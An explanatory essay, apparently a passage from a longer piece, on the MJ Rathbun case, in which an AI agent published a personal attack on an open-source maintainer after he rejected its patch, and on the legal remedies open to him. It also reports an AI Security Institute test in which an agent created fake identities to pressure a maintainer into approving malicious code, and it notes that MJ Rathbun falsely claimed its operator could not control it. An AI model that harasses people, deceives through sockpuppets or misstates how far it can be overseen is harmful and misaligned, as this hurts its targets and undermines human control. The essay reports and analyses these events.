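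Some people doubted the story before the operator appeared. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* argued that nobody could know from the public evidence whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a person pretending to be one. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* called it irresponsible to take the story at face value and thought some human intervention likely. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, found the behaviour plausible for an OpenClaw agent, but added that an owner could easily prompt such behaviour while keeping full control. A reader commenting on Schneier (2026), *Malicious AI*, objected that without the prompt, nobody knows that the agent was autonomous.

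The operator's statement does not answer these doubts, since a hoaxer could have invented it along with the rest. A later case makes the first explanation easier to believe. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that an agent in one of its cyber tests had tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving the code, though nobody had told it to deceive people (Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*).

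A developer who had objected to that code thought he was arguing with a human. According to Ratner, in *The End of Open Source*, the institute later told him that two of the accounts, one posing as an engineer in Germany, belonged to a single agent that had worked on the project for about 34 hours. The institute could explain what had happened because it had run the test. Shambaugh had no such operator to ask, and although an agent can pressure a maintainer without being prompted, this does not prove that MJ Rathbun did so.

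### Why the answer changes little for the victim

Shambaugh argues that both likely explanations are bad news. If the operator ordered the attack, one person can now use agents to research and attack many people with little effort and little risk of being found. If nobody ordered it, an ordinary-looking persona file was enough to make the agent respond to a rejected patch with a personal attack. In either case, the post about him is the same, and so are the search results that a future employer might see.

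He was also unusually well placed to respond. He knew how OpenClaw worked, had already removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, and could spend hours that day writing his own version of events. Someone who had never heard of such agents might have feared a human stalker. For most victims, publishing a short factual reply with a link to the original exchange is probably more urgent than finding out who gave the order, because readers who saw the full thread tended not to side with the agent.

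Whether the operator was malicious or careless matters more to everyone else. Maintainers need to know which they face to decide how to protect themselves, since changing OpenClaw's standard persona file would not stop a malicious operator. A court may also treat someone who ordered a false accusation quite differently from someone who never read it.

### Getting the operator's name from a court

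Reporting the account to the platform is the easiest remedy. GitHub hosted both MJ Rathbun's blog and its code, so one company could act against both. A report can get a post hidden or an account suspended, but it won't get the victim compensation, and American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users publish. A victim who wants damages therefore has to find the operator.

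In the United States this usually takes two rounds of orders:

1. The victim sues an unnamed defendant, "Doe", and asks for a subpoena that requires the platform to hand over the account's email address and login records.
2. The account holder normally gets notice and can object. In *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), a California appeal court required evidence for each element of a libel claim before a critic lost their anonymity.
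3. If the court allows the subpoena, the records may show the internet address from which someone used the account.
4. A second subpoena asks the internet provider or hosting company which customer had that address.

The virtual machine would not by itself have protected MJ Rathbun's operator from such a search. It kept the agent away from personal files, but it still needed an internet connection, and somebody paid for that connection or for a rented server. Searches fail more often because the operator used a service that hides addresses, a company has already deleted its logs, or the trail leads to a country that will not help. English courts can make a similar disclosure order, known as a Norwich Pharmacal order, against a company whose service a wrongdoer used.

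California gives victims one year to sue for libel, including the time they spend identifying whom to sue, which is one reason to file against a "Doe" early. Under California law, they may also have to pay the other side's legal fees if a court dismisses a claim over public speech at an early stage.

Shambaugh might find it difficult to win a libel case over the attack. Libel requires a false statement of fact, and "insecurity, plain and simple" is closer to an opinion. He would have to identify invented details that were both false and damaging. He also described the attack as "ineffectual", which would keep any damages low. A maintainer whom an agent falsely accused of theft would have a far stronger claim.

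### Is "I did not tell it to" a defence?

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. A person who runs an OpenClaw agent has surely used it, and may have modified it by rewriting its files.

The law began as AB 316, a bill by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell. Her *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) shows that she had chatbots and children's self-harm in mind, but the law's wording is not limited to them. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow but targeted. It does not make operators liable for everything their agents do, because a defendant can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. The victim must also show that California law applies, which is hard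 to do before anyone knows where the operator lives.

An operator would therefore have to argue that they could not have expected the harm, rather than blame the machine. An analysis of the bill by the California Legislature (2025) notes that California already makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. MJ Rathbun's operator could say with some support that the attack was a surprise, since no similar case was known and the instructions were about fixing bugs. But the operator had also told the agent to blog often and answer critics without asking, and its persona file told it to push back and not to "stand down". The instruction "You respond, dont ask me" is evidence that the operator did not dictate the post, but also that they had given up the chance to stop it.

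The defence gets weaker with time. Before 11 February, an operator could plausibly claim never to have heard of an agent doing this. Once the agent had reported the backlash, its operator knew what it had done and left it running. An operator who starts a similar agent today would have trouble calling such an attack unforeseeable. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI as a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. Jurors could apply the same reasoning to a hobbyist, although they might expect less of one.

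Not having read the post would help the operator more if the person suing for libel were a public figure than if they were a private person. A private person in the United States generally has to show at least negligence, and letting a program publish claims about named people with no review looks negligent. A public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it, which an operator who never saw the statement can more easily deny. Shambaugh gave interviews after the attack, but the Supreme Court has held that libel defendants cannot turn someone into a public figure by attacking that person.

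A victim could try an ordinary negligence claim instead, but American courts are wary of letting people use one to get around the limits on libel claims. Negligence fits other kinds of harm better, such as the deletion of a project's files by an agent.

The 2026 rulings on false statements by AI concern companies, not hobbyists. On 9 June, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for AI search summaries that had tied two publishers to scams. Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that the court called the summaries "the defendant's own statements" and rejected Google's argument that users could check the sources. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) take the principle further and argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. The Munich judgment does not go that far. It relied partly on the summaries being an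 expression of Google's business, and MJ Rathbun's operator did not run a business.

On 24 July, a US court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's libel suit against Google over its AI's output, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling only lets the case continue, so Google may still win. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses one of Starbuck's theories, that the chatbot's own answers incriminate its maker. MJ Rathbun's contradictory remarks about who had deployed it are a good reason for courts to be careful with such evidence.

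In an earlier American case, the radio host Mark Walters lost a libel suit against OpenAI, which had argued, among other things, that it warned ChatGPT's users about false output. An operator whose agent publishes a confident blog post with no such warning could not easily make that argument.

The agent offered its own defence, arguing in a comment from its account that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, but an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. This is factually wrong, because an operator can require approval before each post, take away the agent's logins or switch it off. MJ Rathbun's operator had all three options throughout the 59 hours.

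### The risk of a mob

While investigating, Shambaugh found clues to where the operator lived and what sort of person they were. He kept the clues to himself because he did not think "a witch hunt" would be productive. The operator's statement had already complained about "the mob", and many readers were angry enough to make the fear of one believable.

The people a mob finds may also be innocent. One of Shambaugh's readers ran the agent's profile picture through an image search and found Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who studied crabs and died in 1943. That did no harm, but the search could as easily have led to a living namesake. An agent can also supply a false lead. When TomWikiAssist gave Wikipedia's editors a man's full name, they had to consider whether it was one. Anyone who publishes the wrong name may face a libel claim.

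Investigators should give clues about the operator's identity to the platform, a lawyer or the police, and keep them out of public posts. There is a fair argument for naming the operator publicly. The attack used Shambaugh's real name and will turn up in searches for years, while the operator has faced no visible consequences. An anonymous apology is easy to make, and its author can start another agent the next day. But a court can order the operator to pay without strangers learning their home address beforehand, and GitHub can suspend the operator's accounts without publishing a name.

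Shambaugh told the operator from the start that they could contact him anonymously. Within a week he had the persona file, a description of the set-up and a sample of the instructions, though he could not verify them. If he had threatened to expose the operator, they might well have wiped the machine, which held the only full set of logs. A victim who may want to sue can make the same offer, but should first ask the platform to keep its login records, because an operator who has made contact anonymously can disappear again.
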